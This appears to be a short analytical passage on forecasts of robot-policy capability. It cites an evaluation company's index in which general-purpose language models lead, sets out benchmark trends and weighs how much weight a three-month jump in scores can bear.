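Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, makes a more testable prediction in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Its index ranks language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot architecture. The company reports that relative capabilities rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before, and credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for the increase. If that pace holds, it expects the top system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading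 real-robot benchmark within a year, each in minutes and for about $12.

The forecast depends heavily on which trend continues. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. If the ratio of completed to uncompleted tasks kept growing as fast as it did in those three months, the share would reach about 95% by November 2027, compared with 55% at the previous year's rate.

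Three months and two models are little evidence for the faster figure. New tests will help, including Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which lets each model practise a task for five episodes, keep only its own notes and code, and then try ten new scenes. If the next few general-purpose models improve as much as Astra did over GPT-5.5, the faster forecast will look reasonable. If they mostly get better at tasks Astra can already do, while scores on tower-building and in-hand rotation stay near zero, the jump in autumn 2026 was probably a one-off.
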